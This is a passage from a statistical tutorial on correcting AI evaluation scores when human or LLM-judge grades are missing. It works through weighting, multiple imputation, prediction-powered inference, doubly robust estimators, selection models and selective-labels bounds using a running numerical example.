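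Pooling classes can close some gaps. Little and Vartivarian had to exclude more than 100 simulated samples in several of their settings because some class had no respondents, and they note that researchers would probably pool classes in practice. Pooling is reasonable when a small class has no grades by chance. It is much harder to justify when a rule keeps the whole class from being graded, because the reason for the rule, such as difficulty or danger, may also affect accuracy.

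Dropping the outputs that don't fit a class also changes what the score describes. In the user feedback experiment, the clustering program couldn't assign 9,768 of the 20,000 responses to any topic, and the analysis left them out. A developer who used this method on real traffic would have a corrected score for only about half of it.

### Checking the weights

A regression can hide the fact that a topic has no graded answers. If its only feature is prompt type, it gives the virus answers a propensity of 0.5, like any other science answer, and the weights still add up to 1,000. The evaluator can find the gap by adding up the weights for each topic.

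| Topic | Outputs | Graded | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 700 |
| Viruses | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Other science | 250 | 150 | 300 |

This check works only for topics that the log records, so it helps to repeat it by harness, by prompt format, and with finer categories than those used for weighting. The largest weights and the effective sample size within each topic show which topics rest on very few grades.

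A second check uses a feature that is known for every output but was not used to compute the weights. Lohr, Riddles and Morganstein, in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*, compare the average of such a feature over the full sample with its weighted average over the respondents. Suppose an older model answered all 1,000 prompts and got 66% right, but its weighted accuracy on the 815 prompts with a graded answer is 69%. Unless the difference is due to chance, the graded prompts are still too easy after weighting. Because the 815 prompts are part of the 1,000, an ordinary test for two separate samples would be wrong. Lohr and colleagues derive standard errors that account for the overlap.

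The confidence interval also has to account for the weights being estimates. One way is to resample the outputs many times and measure how much the score varies. *The effect of multiple weighting steps on variance estimation* reports evidence from particular surveys that every weighting step has to be repeated in each resample, although doing so made little difference in one survey of student grants. The repetition takes only computing time, so an evaluator may as well refit the propensities, redo the raking and reapply the deployment weights each time. A resample that leaves some topic with no grades suggests that the topic's weight is based on too few graded outputs.

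## Filling in missing grades with models and LLM judges

Imputation fills in each missing grade and then calculates the score from all the grades, whereas weighting makes the graded answers count for more. The filled-in grades can come from a simple rule, a statistical model or an LLM judge.

### One value per gap

The simplest rule replaces each missing grade with the average grade of similar outputs. In the running example, each of the 35 ungraded routine answers gets 0.8 and each of the 150 ungraded science answers gets 0.5. This adds 103 correct answers to the 607 graded correct, for an estimated accuracy of 71.0%. Weighting by prompt type gives the same result because both methods assume that ungraded answers are as accurate as graded ones of the same type.

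Hot-deck imputation fills in a missing grade by copying the grade of a randomly chosen graded output of the same type. The name dates from the punched-card era, when the copied value came from the deck the machine was processing. Copying keeps the mix of right and wrong answers realistic. Filling each gap with the most likely grade would mark all 35 ungraded routine answers correct, although only about 28 are likely to be.

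Scoring every missing grade as zero is also imputation, because it assumes that none of the 185 ungraded answers is correct. It gives 60.7%, the lower worst-case bound.

All these rules make the result look too precise, because the usual standard error formula counts filled-in grades as real ones. Applied to 1,000 grades, it gives a standard error of 1.4 points with hot-deck values. With class averages it gives 1.3, because 185 outputs now have no spread within their type. The correct standard errors are 1.8 points for the hot deck, where random copying adds some noise, and 1.7 for class averages, the same as for weighting.

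### Multiple imputation

Rubin's 1987 solution is to fill in the missing grades several times with different random values. Each completed dataset gives a score and a standard error, and the variation between the scores shows how much uncertainty the missing grades add. Suppose five rounds on the running example give these results.

| Round | Score | Squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 2.10 |
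| 2 | 71.4% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 70.6% | 2.08 |
| 4 | 72.2% | 2.01 |
| 5 | 70.9% | 2.06 |

The combined score is the plain average, 71.0%. For its variance, let *W* be the average of the squared standard errors, *B* the variance of the scores across rounds, and *M* the number of rounds:

Total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

Here *W* is 2.06 and *B* is 0.745, so the total is 2.06 + 1.2 × 0.745 = 2.95, and the standard error is its square root, 1.7 points. The factor 1.2 is 1 + 1/*M* with *M* = 5, where the 1/*M* accounts for running only five rounds instead of infinitely many.

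The random values have to reflect uncertainty about both which ungraded science answers are right and what their true accuracy is, since the 50% comes from only 150 grades. Each round should therefore draw a plausible accuracy for each type, then draw the individual grades. Repeating a plain hot deck skips the first step and would give a standard error of only about 1.6, even with many rounds.

Like weighting, multiple imputation as used here assumes that grades are missing at random (MAR), and its standard error doesn't allow for that assumption being wrong.

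### Prediction-powered inference

An LLM judge can read each ungraded answer, so it has more to go on than the prompt type. But judges make mistakes, and the mistakes often lean one way. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, averages the judge's verdicts over all the outputs and then subtracts the judge's average error on those that also have a human grade. With *J* for the judge's verdict and *Y* for the human grade, each 0 or 1, and *g* human grades among *n* outputs, the estimate is

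Estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *J* − (1/*g*) × Σ (*J* − *Y*)

The first sum covers all outputs and the second only those with a human grade. If the evaluator chose the human-graded outputs at random, the second term estimates the judge's average error over the whole set, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

Variance = Var(*Y*)/*n* + (1/*g* − 1/*n*) × Var(*J* − *Y*)

The first term is the sampling error that would remain if people had graded everything. The second is the error added by having only *g* human grades. It is small when the judge's errors vary little from one output to the next, and zero if the judge is always too generous by the same amount.

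Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 outputs, of which 70% are correct, and pays for human grades on 300 of them chosen at random. The table compares two judges that each pass 76% of the outputs. One disagrees with the human grade on 12% of outputs and the other on 30%.

| Standard error | Judge disagrees on 12% | Judge disagrees on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 2.65 points | 2.65 points |
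| PPI | 1.99 points | 3.13 points |
| PPI with a tuned multiplier | 1.90 points | 2.57 points |

With the better judge, the 300 human grades give an estimate about as precise as 530 human grades would alone, but adding the worse judge makes the estimate less precise than using the 300 grades alone. The last row uses PPI++, a later version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. That number is about 0.76 for the better judge and 0.26 for the worse one, so the worse judge has little effect on the estimate.

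Adding more judge verdicts soon stops helping, because the second term depends mostly on the number of human grades. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the share of relevant products among a search engine's top four results. With 30 human-labeled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts on 60,000 searches from Claude 3 Sonnet, an old model by 2026, lowered it to 3.50 points, but verdicts on 3,000 searches lowered it nearly as much.

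### What random grading guarantees

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, state that PPI requires human grades to be missing completely at random. Divekar lists the related limitation that the human-labeled searches must come from the same distribution as the others. An evaluator can meet the PPI condition by picking outputs for human grading at random, but usually not by reusing whatever grades happen to exist.

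Chen and colleagues tested several ways of correcting an LLM judge on votes from Chatbot Arena. They took about 400 to 500 votes for each of three pairs of models, kept a random 10% of the human votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. They repeated the random split 1,000 times and checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate from all the human votes. Without correction, the interval contained that win rate 0% of the time for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. With PPI++ and two closely related methods, it did so close to 90% of the time, but the intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

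That is still too wide to separate the true win rates of 45%, 50% and 52%. The correction made the judges safe to use, but they seem to have added no precision, since an ordinary 90% interval from the 40 to 50 human votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. Both judges were weak on these data. In the worst cases, the share of human wins and the share of human losses they recognized added up to 1.14, and random guessing would give 1.

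### The judge in the running example

Suppose a new LLM judge gives a verdict on all 1,000 answers in the running example, including those the original judge failed to grade. The 815 existing grades are accurate, so we can use them in place of human grades.

| | Routine | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, graded answers | 559 of 665 (84.1%) | 90 of 150 (60.0%) | 649 of 815 (79.6%) |
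| Judge passes, ungraded answers | 29 of 35 (82.9%) | 66 of 150 (44.0%) | 95 of 185 (51.4%) |
| Judge passes, all answers | 588 of 700 (84.0%) | 156 of 300 (52.0%) | 744 of 1,000 (74.4%) |
| Correct among graded | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Judge's average error on graded | +4.1 points | +10.0 points | +5.2 points |
| Corrected score | 79.9% | 42.0% | 69.2% |

The judge's grades alone give 74.4%, which is close to the complete-case mean of 74.5% only by coincidence. Including the weak science answers that the complete-case mean leaves out lowers the judge's figure, but the judge's leniency raises it by almost the same amount.

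Pooled PPI subtracts the average error of 5.2 points from the judge's 74.4% and gives 69.2%. Correcting within each prompt type and then combining the types in their 70:30 proportions gives 68.6%. The pooled correction is too small because the judge is more lenient on science, which makes up 30% of all answers but only 18% of the graded ones. With the right proportions, the judge's average error would be 0.7 × 4.1 + 0.3 × 10.0 = 5.8 points.

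PPI can also be read as imputation. The pooled estimate equals the 607 correct graded answers plus the judge's 95 passes among the 185 ungraded answers, minus 5.2% of 185 to correct for the judge's leniency, all divided by 1,000. This assumes that the judge is as lenient on the ungraded answers as on the graded ones overall. The version by prompt type assumes this only within each type, which is more plausible but not guaranteed. If 74 of the 185 answers are actually correct, the judge passed 21 too many, and the correction by type removes only about 16, so the estimate is half a percentage point too high. The error would be larger if graders had tended to skip long, confident answers that the judge also wrongly passes.

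The judge passed 60% of the graded science answers but only 44% of the ungraded ones, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Ungraded science answers are therefore probably worse than graded ones, unless the judge was harsher on them. This difference, which the 815 grades alone could not show, is why the correction by type gives 68.6% when weighting by type gave 71.0%.

The published PPI formula from Chen and colleagues averages the judge's verdicts only over outputs without a human grade. With random grading this makes almost no difference, because the ungraded outputs resemble the rest. But in the running example, the formula would give 51.4 − 5.2 = 46.2%, which describes only the 185 ungraded answers, not the whole system.

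### Three ways to correct the same judge

Instead of subtracting a judge's average error, an evaluator can estimate the probability that an answer is correct given the judge's verdict. In the example with 10,000 outputs, an answer has an 88% chance of being correct if the better judge passes it and a 12.5% chance if that judge fails it. The evaluator can fill in each missing grade with the probability for its verdict. Chen and colleagues show that this approach, with a correction for any remaining average error, gives the smallest possible variance in large samples when the outputs to grade are chosen at random. For right-or-wrong grades, it is equivalent to PPI++.

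The Rogan-Gladen method, from the study of medical tests, works backward from the judge's error rates. The better judge passes 96% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If *w* is the share of outputs it passes, the estimated accuracy is

(*w* − 0.30) / (0.96 − 0.30)

With random grading, the judge passes 76% of the graded outputs and about the same share of the ungraded ones, and all three methods estimate that 70% of the ungraded outputs are correct. But if the grading wasn't random, the judge might pass only 50% of the ungraded outputs.

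| Method | What must be the same for graded and ungraded outputs | Estimated accuracy of the ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average error | The judge's average error | 44% |
| Use the meaning of each verdict | The chance that a passed or failed answer is correct | 50% |
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers | 30% |

All three rows use the same data, so the 20-point range comes entirely from the assumptions. Most proofs that two methods are equivalent require random grading, so an evaluator who cites one should check whether it does.

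Rogan-Gladen also produces very wide intervals when the judge is poor, because it divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, which is then close to zero. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and judges that were right 60% of the time, Chen and colleagues found its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On the Chatbot Arena votes, they were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful.

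Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to keep error-rate models stable when human grades are scarce. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human grades. In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best comparable methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30% when few human grades were available. These gains reduce the typical error by up to about 5% and 16%, which is useful but not enough to make up for having far too few human grades.

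The method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Shen and colleagues analyze the simpler case in which the evaluator assumes fixed error rates for the judge. If the assumed rates are wrong, the bias remains however much data the evaluator collects, so a method without this assumption does better once there is enough data. The failure rate determines which wrong assumption matters more. When 5% of outputs are failures, a one-percentage-point error in how often the judge flags good outputs biases the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as the same error in how often it catches bad ones. Safety evaluations often look for rare failures, so they need plenty of human grades on harmless outputs as well as suspicious ones.

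### Combining a grade model with response propensities

Weighting relies on a model of which outputs get graded, while imputation relies on a model of the grades. The augmented inverse-propensity estimator uses both. Let *m* be the grade that a model predicts for an output. It could be the judge's verdict or the average accuracy for the prompt type. Averaging *m* over all outputs gives an estimate whose error is the average of *m* − *y*, where *y* is the true grade. This error is visible only for graded outputs, but dividing each visible error by the output's response propensity *p* makes them stand for the rest. Subtracting the weighted errors gives

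Estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*m* + (*R*/*p*) × (*y* − *m*)]

where *R* is 1 if the output has a grade and 0 if it doesn't. Both versions of PPI in the running example are special cases, with the judge's verdict as *m*. The pooled version uses a propensity of 0.815 for every output, and the version by type uses 0.95 for routine answers and 0.50 for science answers.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right. To see why, subtract the true mean from the estimate. What remains is the average of (*R*/*p* − 1) × (*y* − *m*). Now suppose that grades are MAR, and write *p*\* for an output's true propensity and *m*\* for the true average grade of outputs with its features. Over many repetitions of the grading, *R* averages *p*\* and *y* averages *m*\*, so the expected error is the average over all outputs of

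(*p*\*/*p* − 1) × (*m*\* − *m*)

The first factor is zero for every output if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero for every output if the grade model is right. Either way, every product is zero, and the estimate approaches the true score as the number of outputs grows.

For this numerical check, we assume that grades in the running example are MAR within each prompt type, so the true score is 71.0%. The wrong models in this table ignore prompt type.

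| Grade model (routine, science) | Propensity model (routine, science) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 80%, 50% | Right: 95%, 50% | 71.0% |
| Right: 80%, 50% | Wrong: 81.5%, 81.5% | 71.0% |
| Wrong: 74.5%, 74.5% | Right: 95%, 50% | 71.0% |
| Wrong: 74.5%, 74.5% | Wrong: 81.5%, 81.5% | 74.5% |

With both models wrong, the estimate is back at the complete-case mean, 3.5 points too high.

The error in the combined estimate depends on how wrong both models are, because their errors multiply. Suppose both models are right about routine answers, but for science answers each estimates 60% when the correct figure is 50%. The grade model alone would give 74.0%, and weighting alone would give 68.5%. Together they give 71.5%, which is half a point too high.

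The multiplication can also increase the error. Suppose graders reached only 30 of the 300 science answers, so the true propensity is 10%, but the propensity model estimates 2%. Each graded science answer then gets a weight of 50 instead of 10. With the same 60% from the grade model, the doubly robust estimate falls to 59.0%, which is 12 points too low. The grade model alone would have been only 3 points too high. An evaluator should therefore check the largest weights before trusting a doubly robust estimate, as with ordinary weighting.

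Double robustness doesn't help if both models lack the same important feature. The first three rows of the table would still show 71.0% if the true score were 68.1%, because both models treat all science answers alike. Adding the judge's verdict as a feature could help them distinguish between those answers.

### Choosing outputs for human grading

An evaluator who decides which outputs people grade can make the propensity model correct by design. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method for outputs that arrive one at a time. LLM judges grade each output, and the software then randomly decides whether to send it to a person, using a probability it sets for that output. The probability can depend on the judges' verdicts and all earlier human grades, but it never falls below a fixed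 minimum. Because the probabilities are known, the estimate stays valid even if every judge is biased. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the method's intervals also stay valid if the evaluator watches the results and stops as soon as the intervals are narrow enough.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences. With three cheap judges, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

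It is most efficient for people to grade each kind of output at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its human grades. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.4 for routine answers (80% correct) and 0.5 for science answers (50% correct), so science answers should go to a person 25% more often. Disagreement among several LLM judges, which many evaluators use instead, is a poor guide to where a human grade is needed because judges can agree about an answer and all be wrong. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, choosing outputs by judge disagreement did markedly worse than choosing uniformly at random, choosing by the judges' average uncertainty did about as well as random, and a learned rule saved about 10% of the human labels.

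The guarantee holds only if a person grades every output the draw selects. Some selection methods lack it by design. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores track human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of outputs and sends people the one on which the judge's correlation with other LLMs best matches its correlation on the full set. Across 15 data sets, this lowered the average error of that estimate by 18.7% compared with using one random subset. However, the method doesn't estimate the score itself. The outputs it selects also no longer have known propensities, so an evaluator who reused their human grades for PPI would lose the proof that PPI is unbiased.

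### Judge verdicts without human grades

Every method so far needs some human grades. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that using several judges, or asking one judge several times, is not a substitute for them. Suppose a judge passes 70% of outputs. All the outputs could be correct, with the judge wrongly failing 30% of them, or all could be incorrect, with the judge wrongly passing 70%. Any accuracy in between is also possible if the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

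The same argument works for any number of judges. Let *T* be the share of outputs that are correct. The share of outputs with a given pattern of verdicts, such as "pass, pass, fail", is

*T* × (its share among correct outputs) + (1 − *T*) × (its share among wrong outputs)

If the pattern is equally common among correct and wrong outputs, *T* cancels out, and the data fit every value of *T* from 0 to 100%. Older methods for combining raters avoid this by assuming that raters make independent mistakes, which is hard to believe of language models with overlapping training data. Assuming that correct outputs get at least as many passes as wrong ones isn't enough either, because the two could still get the same number.

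Some accuracies are still more plausible than others. Most people would expect a modern judge to have some ability to tell right from wrong. But that expectation comes from earlier tests against human grades, and the proof shows that the evaluator has to bring in such evidence.

Even rough evidence can help a lot. If the judge passes at least a share *a* of correct answers and fails at least a share *b* of wrong ones, and passes a share *w* overall, the true share correct lies between

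(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b*  and  *w*/*a*

In the running example, the judge passes 51.4% of the 185 ungraded answers. Suppose earlier tests show that it passes at least 90% of correct answers and fails at least 70% of wrong ones, and that these minimums also hold for the ungraded answers. Then between 30.5% and 57.1% of the ungraded answers are correct, and the overall score lies between 66.3% and 71.3%. The worst-case bounds were 60.7% and 79.2%, so these two assumptions about the judge narrow the range by almost three quarters.

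An evaluator who uses several judges should store each judge's verdict, not just the number of passes. In one application where three language models judged comments for toxicity, using each model's own accuracy roughly halved the width of the range compared with using only the vote count.

### Refusals leave the judge nothing to grade

An LLM judge can fill in a missing grade only if the model wrote an answer. If the model refused, the judge can assess whether the refusal was polite or appropriate, but not whether an answer would have been right. LLM judges will still score a refusal if the software sends them one, as they did in Kashif and colleagues' bias audit, but that score applies only to the refusal.

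PPI can't correct for refusals, because a human expert has no answer to grade either. The missing answer never gets a grade, so its response propensity is zero and there are no judge errors from which to estimate a correction. The 68.6% from the running example therefore covers only the 1,000 answers that the model completed, not the other 100 prompts. If those 100 count as failures, the score over all 1,100 prompts is about 62.3%. If the score should describe what the model would have answered, it could be anywhere from 62.3% to 71.4%, even if the judge-based estimate for the 1,000 is exactly right.

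When a model refuses a prompt, an evaluator can still predict the missing result from how other models did on the same prompt. The evaluator can test this prediction on prompts the model answered but not on the ones it refused, so they should state it as an assumption when publishing the score and give a range.

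## Correcting when missingness depends on the unseen grade

Weighting and most ways of filling in grades assume that right and wrong answers with the same recorded features are equally likely to get a grade. Human grading can easily break this assumption. Suppose a grader compares science answers with a reference solution. She can grade a matching answer in a minute, but she has to work through the derivation of one that doesn't match, because it may be either wrong or right in an unusual form. If she is short of time and skips the answers hardest to check, wrong answers will go ungraded more often than right ones.

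The bias can also run the other way, for example if graders fail bad answers quickly and put off long, correct ones. Sometimes both ends of the scale are underrepresented, or both are overrepresented. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites one study in which the highest and lowest earners were the least likely to report their earnings, and another in which people with extreme opinions were the most likely to post product reviews. The average of such data may be about right even though the spread is wrong.

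In all these cases grades are missing not at random (MNAR), and the graded outputs alone can't show how strongly missingness depends on the grade. Grading a random sample of the ungraded outputs would measure this. An evaluator who can't do that needs something besides the grades, such as a judgment about the size of the gap between graded and ungraded outputs, knowledge of how outputs reached graders, or a second measurement of quality. Each of these requires at least one assumption that the data can't fully test.

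### Pattern-mixture adjustment

A pattern-mixture model describes graded and ungraded outputs separately and states how they differ. In the simplest version, the evaluator assumes that ungraded answers are less accurate than graded answers of the same type by a fixed number of points, *δ*. In the running example, suppose this penalty applies only to science. Weighting by prompt type gave 71.0%, and the 150 ungraded science answers are 15% of all outputs, so

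Score = 71.0 − 0.15 × *δ*

With a penalty of 20 points, 30% of the ungraded science answers are correct instead of 50%, and the score is 68.0%.

| Penalty on ungraded science | Ungraded science correct | All ungraded correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50.0% | 55.7% | 71.0% |
| 6.7 points | 43.3% | 50.3% | 70.0% |
| 20 points | 30.0% | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| 50 points | 0% | 15.1% | 63.5% |

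The second row is the tipping point for the customer with a pass mark of 70%. It corresponds to 93 correct answers among the 185, compared with 103 under weighting, so the pass depends on ten answers that nobody has graded. If the penalty also applied to routine answers, 5.4 points would be enough to turn the pass into a fail.

A fixed penalty barely changes the standard error, because the formula treats *δ* as known. An evaluator who is unsure of *δ* can include that uncertainty in the standard error. If the best guess is 20 points with a standard deviation of 10, the uncertainty about the penalty contributes 1.5 points of error to the score, and the total standard error rises from about 1.7 points to 2.3.

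Anyone can pick a penalty that gives the answer they want. Publishing the tipping point, the penalty at which the conclusion changes, mostly avoids this problem because readers can compare it with their own guess of the right penalty.

### Is a penalty of that size plausible?

A 6.7-point penalty is easier to judge when converted into how often graders must have skipped right and wrong answers. Graders checked 75 correct and 75 incorrect science answers, so each assumption about how many of the other 150 were correct implies a grading rate for both kinds.

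| Ungraded science correct | Share of correct answers graded | Share of wrong answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% (no penalty) | 50% | 50% |
| 43.3% (tipping point) | 54% | 47% |
| 30.0% (20-point penalty) | 63% | 42% |
| 0% | 100% | 33% |

The difference between 54% and 47% is small, so graders who were only slightly more willing to grade correct answers than incorrect ones would bring the system below 70%. A pass based on weighting is therefore fragile. The last row requires graders to have found every correct answer, which is hard to believe.

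Two results from earlier steps suggest a failing score. The 40% that the expert found in the follow-up is about two standard errors below the tipping point. The LLM judge's lower pass rate on ungraded science answers suggests a penalty of roughly 16 points, if the judge was equally lenient on graded and ungraded answers.

Without a follow-up or a judge, the evaluator can ask graders why they skipped answers, or look at grading times. If accuracy falls steadily as grading time rises from two minutes to twenty, the skipped answers may well be even less accurate. This extrapolation could be wrong, because graders may have skipped some answers for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

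### Heckman's two equations

A selection model starts from the grading decision instead. It describes the quality of all outputs, then describes how the chance of getting a grade depends on quality. The economist James Heckman introduced the best-known version in the 1970s. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, use a form for outcomes with two values, which suits right-or-wrong grades. With slightly different signs, it is

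Graded if *zγ* + *u* > 0

Correct if *xβ* + *v* > 0

Here *z* is the list of recorded features that affect whether an answer is graded, *x* is the list that affects its quality, and *γ* and *β* are their coefficients. The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything unrecorded. If they are independent, grades are missing at random once the features are held fixed. If they are positively correlated, answers that graders are more likely to grade for unrecorded reasons also tend to be right.

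For a numerical score *y*, the second equation becomes *y* = *xβ* + *v*. If *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution and *u* has a standard deviation of 1, the average score of graded outputs is

*xβ* + *ρσ* × *φ*(*zγ*)/Φ(*zγ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between *u* and *v*, *σ* is the standard deviation of *v*, and *φ* and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The fraction at the end is the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.11 for a kind of output that graders mark 95% of the time and 0.80 for one that they mark half the time, so the correction is largest where grades are scarcest. The evaluator estimates *γ* from which outputs have a grade, calculates the ratio for each graded output, and adds it to a regression of the scores on *x*. Its coefficient estimates *ρσ*.

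This works badly if *z* and *x* contain the same features. In the running example, science answers could score lower because science is hard, or their graded scores could be misleading because graders chose which ones to mark. Prompt type alone can't separate these explanations. The data give two graded accuracies, 80% and 50%, but the model has three unknowns: the true accuracy of each type and *ρ*. Setting *ρ* to 0, 0.32 or 0.5 fits the grades equally well, but implies that 50%, 30% or 19% of the ungraded science answers are correct, respectively.

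The evaluator therefore needs an instrument, a feature that affects whether an output gets a grade but doesn't affect its quality. Random assignment to graders who differ in how many answers they skip is a good candidate.

### Two graders with different habits

Suppose the evaluator split the 300 science answers at random between a patient grader and a hurried one. Together they graded the same 150 answers as before and found 75 correct.

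| | Patient grader | Hurried grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 150 | 150 |
| Graded | 120 | 30 |
| Correct among graded | 52 (43%) | 23 (77%) |
| Lowest possible accuracy of the pile | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Highest possible accuracy of the pile | 54.7% | 95.3% |

Because the answers were assigned to the graders at random, the two piles should be about equally good. If grades were missing at random, both graders would find about the same accuracy. The gap of 33 points is more than three standard errors, so at least one grader, most likely the hurried one, was skipping wrong answers more often than right ones. The evaluator could test this only because there was a record of which grader received each answer.

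Fitting the normal selection model to these counts gives *ρ* = 0.68 and a true science accuracy of about 36%. If the ungraded routine answers resemble the graded ones, the overall score is 66.7%.

That figure depends heavily on the normal curve. The patient grader skipped 30 answers, and the model implies that only one or two of them are right, because it extends the pattern between the two graders to answers neither would mark. But the grades in the table are also consistent with his having skipped those 30 for another reason, such as notation he couldn't read. If they are as accurate as the answers he did mark, 13 are right and the overall score is 69.0%.

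Some newer methods don't assume a normal distribution. Khan and colleagues estimate each case's tendency to be selected, then estimate the shape of the correction from the data. Their method still requires the unrecorded influences to be independent of the recorded features, and it estimates *β*, the effect of each feature on the outcome. An evaluator could use *β* to learn whether longer answers are more often correct, but *β* alone isn't enough to estimate what share of all answers is correct.

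### Selective labels

The two graders resemble judges deciding bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the data contain no outcome for defendants kept in jail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction for comparing an algorithm with human judges on such data.

Suppose judges receive cases at random. The most lenient one hears 100 cases and releases 80 people, of whom 12 fail to return. A stricter judge releases 60 of 100, and nine fail to return. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 80 released defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the 20 riskiest. The analyst can then compare the algorithm with the stricter judge using only known outcomes. If seven of the 12 who failed to return are among the 20 removed, the algorithm would have released 60 people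 with five failures, compared with the stricter judge's nine.

Contraction can't evaluate a release rate above the lenient judge's 80%, because nobody saw what the other 20 defendants would have done if released. It also counts those 20 as detained, so it doesn't test what would happen if the algorithm released any of them. The result can be noisy if the lenient judge heard few cases.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrument and derives bounds. Each decision-maker's cases give a lower and an upper bound on the true value, which must lie between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. In the grading example, both of these come from the patient grader and put science accuracy between 34.7% and 54.7%, compared with a worst-case range of 25% to 75%. The overall score is then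 between 63.6% and 73.1%, without any assumption about why either grader skipped answers.

With more graders, the limits can come from different people. A grader who confirms many correct answers raises the lower limit, and one who catches many errors lowers the upper limit. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, similarly notes that a recent method by Ben-Michael and colleagues gets tighter limits by combining two groups of decision-makers than by relying on the most lenient one. But if many graders each grade only a few answers, the highest of their noisy lower limits will often be too high by chance, so the range will look narrower than it should.

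An exact estimate needs one more assumption. Chen, Li and Mao's formula divides the difference in correct answers found by the difference in answers graded. For the two graders, this is (52 − 23)/(120 − 30), or 32%. If the patient grader would mark everything that the hurried one would, 32% is the accuracy of the answers that only the patient grader would mark. That equals the accuracy of all 300 answers only if those answers are typical, and answers that a hurried person skips probably aren't. The 32% is slightly below the lower limit of 34.7%, though sampling error could explain that.

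Chen, Li and Mao tested both approaches on 10,459 loan applications with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained on the bounds outperformed those trained on the exact formula, even in the simulation that satisfied the extra assumption. The researchers suggest this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

### What carries over to AI outputs

A grader decides both whether an answer gets a grade and what that grade is, whereas a bail judge decides whether to release someone but has no say in recording whether that person returns. If the patient grader is also more generous with borderline answers, assignment affects the grade itself and can't serve as an instrument. The evaluator can check for this by giving both graders the same 50 answers and requiring a verdict on every one.

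The match is closer when a company's staff decide which AI-written replies to send to customers, and only the replies they send have an outcome, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Contraction could then compare an LLM judge's choices with a strict reviewer's, but it would not estimate the accuracy of all the replies the model wrote.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' result, as D'Amour explains it, can help compare two ways of working. For example, the company could randomly divide 2,000 replies between reviewers who see an LLM judge's advice and reviewers who don't.

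| | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sent | 600 | 650 |
| Good replies sent | 540 | 600 |
| Bad replies sent | 60 | 50 |

Nobody knows how many of the unsent replies were good. But random assignment gives both groups about the same total number of good replies, and this total cancels out when we compare the groups. The group with the judge must therefore have held back about 60 fewer good replies than the other group. It also sent 10 fewer bad ones.

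The same trick doesn't work for an LLM judge that acts alone, because it would have sent some replies that the reviewers held back, and no customer ever received those. D'Amour describes this problem from his work for a small-loan company. He could check loans that a loan officer had approved and the software would have refused, but not the reverse. The range of possible results grows with the share of cases that the humans rejected and the AI would accept.

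In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the best achievable trade-offs between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. They still need MAR and positivity, the same two conditions that weighting requires, to get exact trade-offs. Without any restriction on selection, they get a range. But for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes reject an existing algorithm even when the range is wide, by constructing an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

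Positivity often fails when human decisions determine which cases get a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where some defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for release. They propose that when experts almost always reject a kind of case, the analyst should fill in the missing label with the outcome the experts evidently expected. This requires the experts to be right when they agree. Marking answers wrong because every grader skips them seems safe if the answers consist of repeated symbols, but not if they are 40-page proofs that graders skip because they take too long to read.

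### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analyzed in 1983. It arises when the result of a new diagnostic test influences which patients also get the definitive test. The same bias arises when people check an LLM judge mainly on the outputs it flagged.

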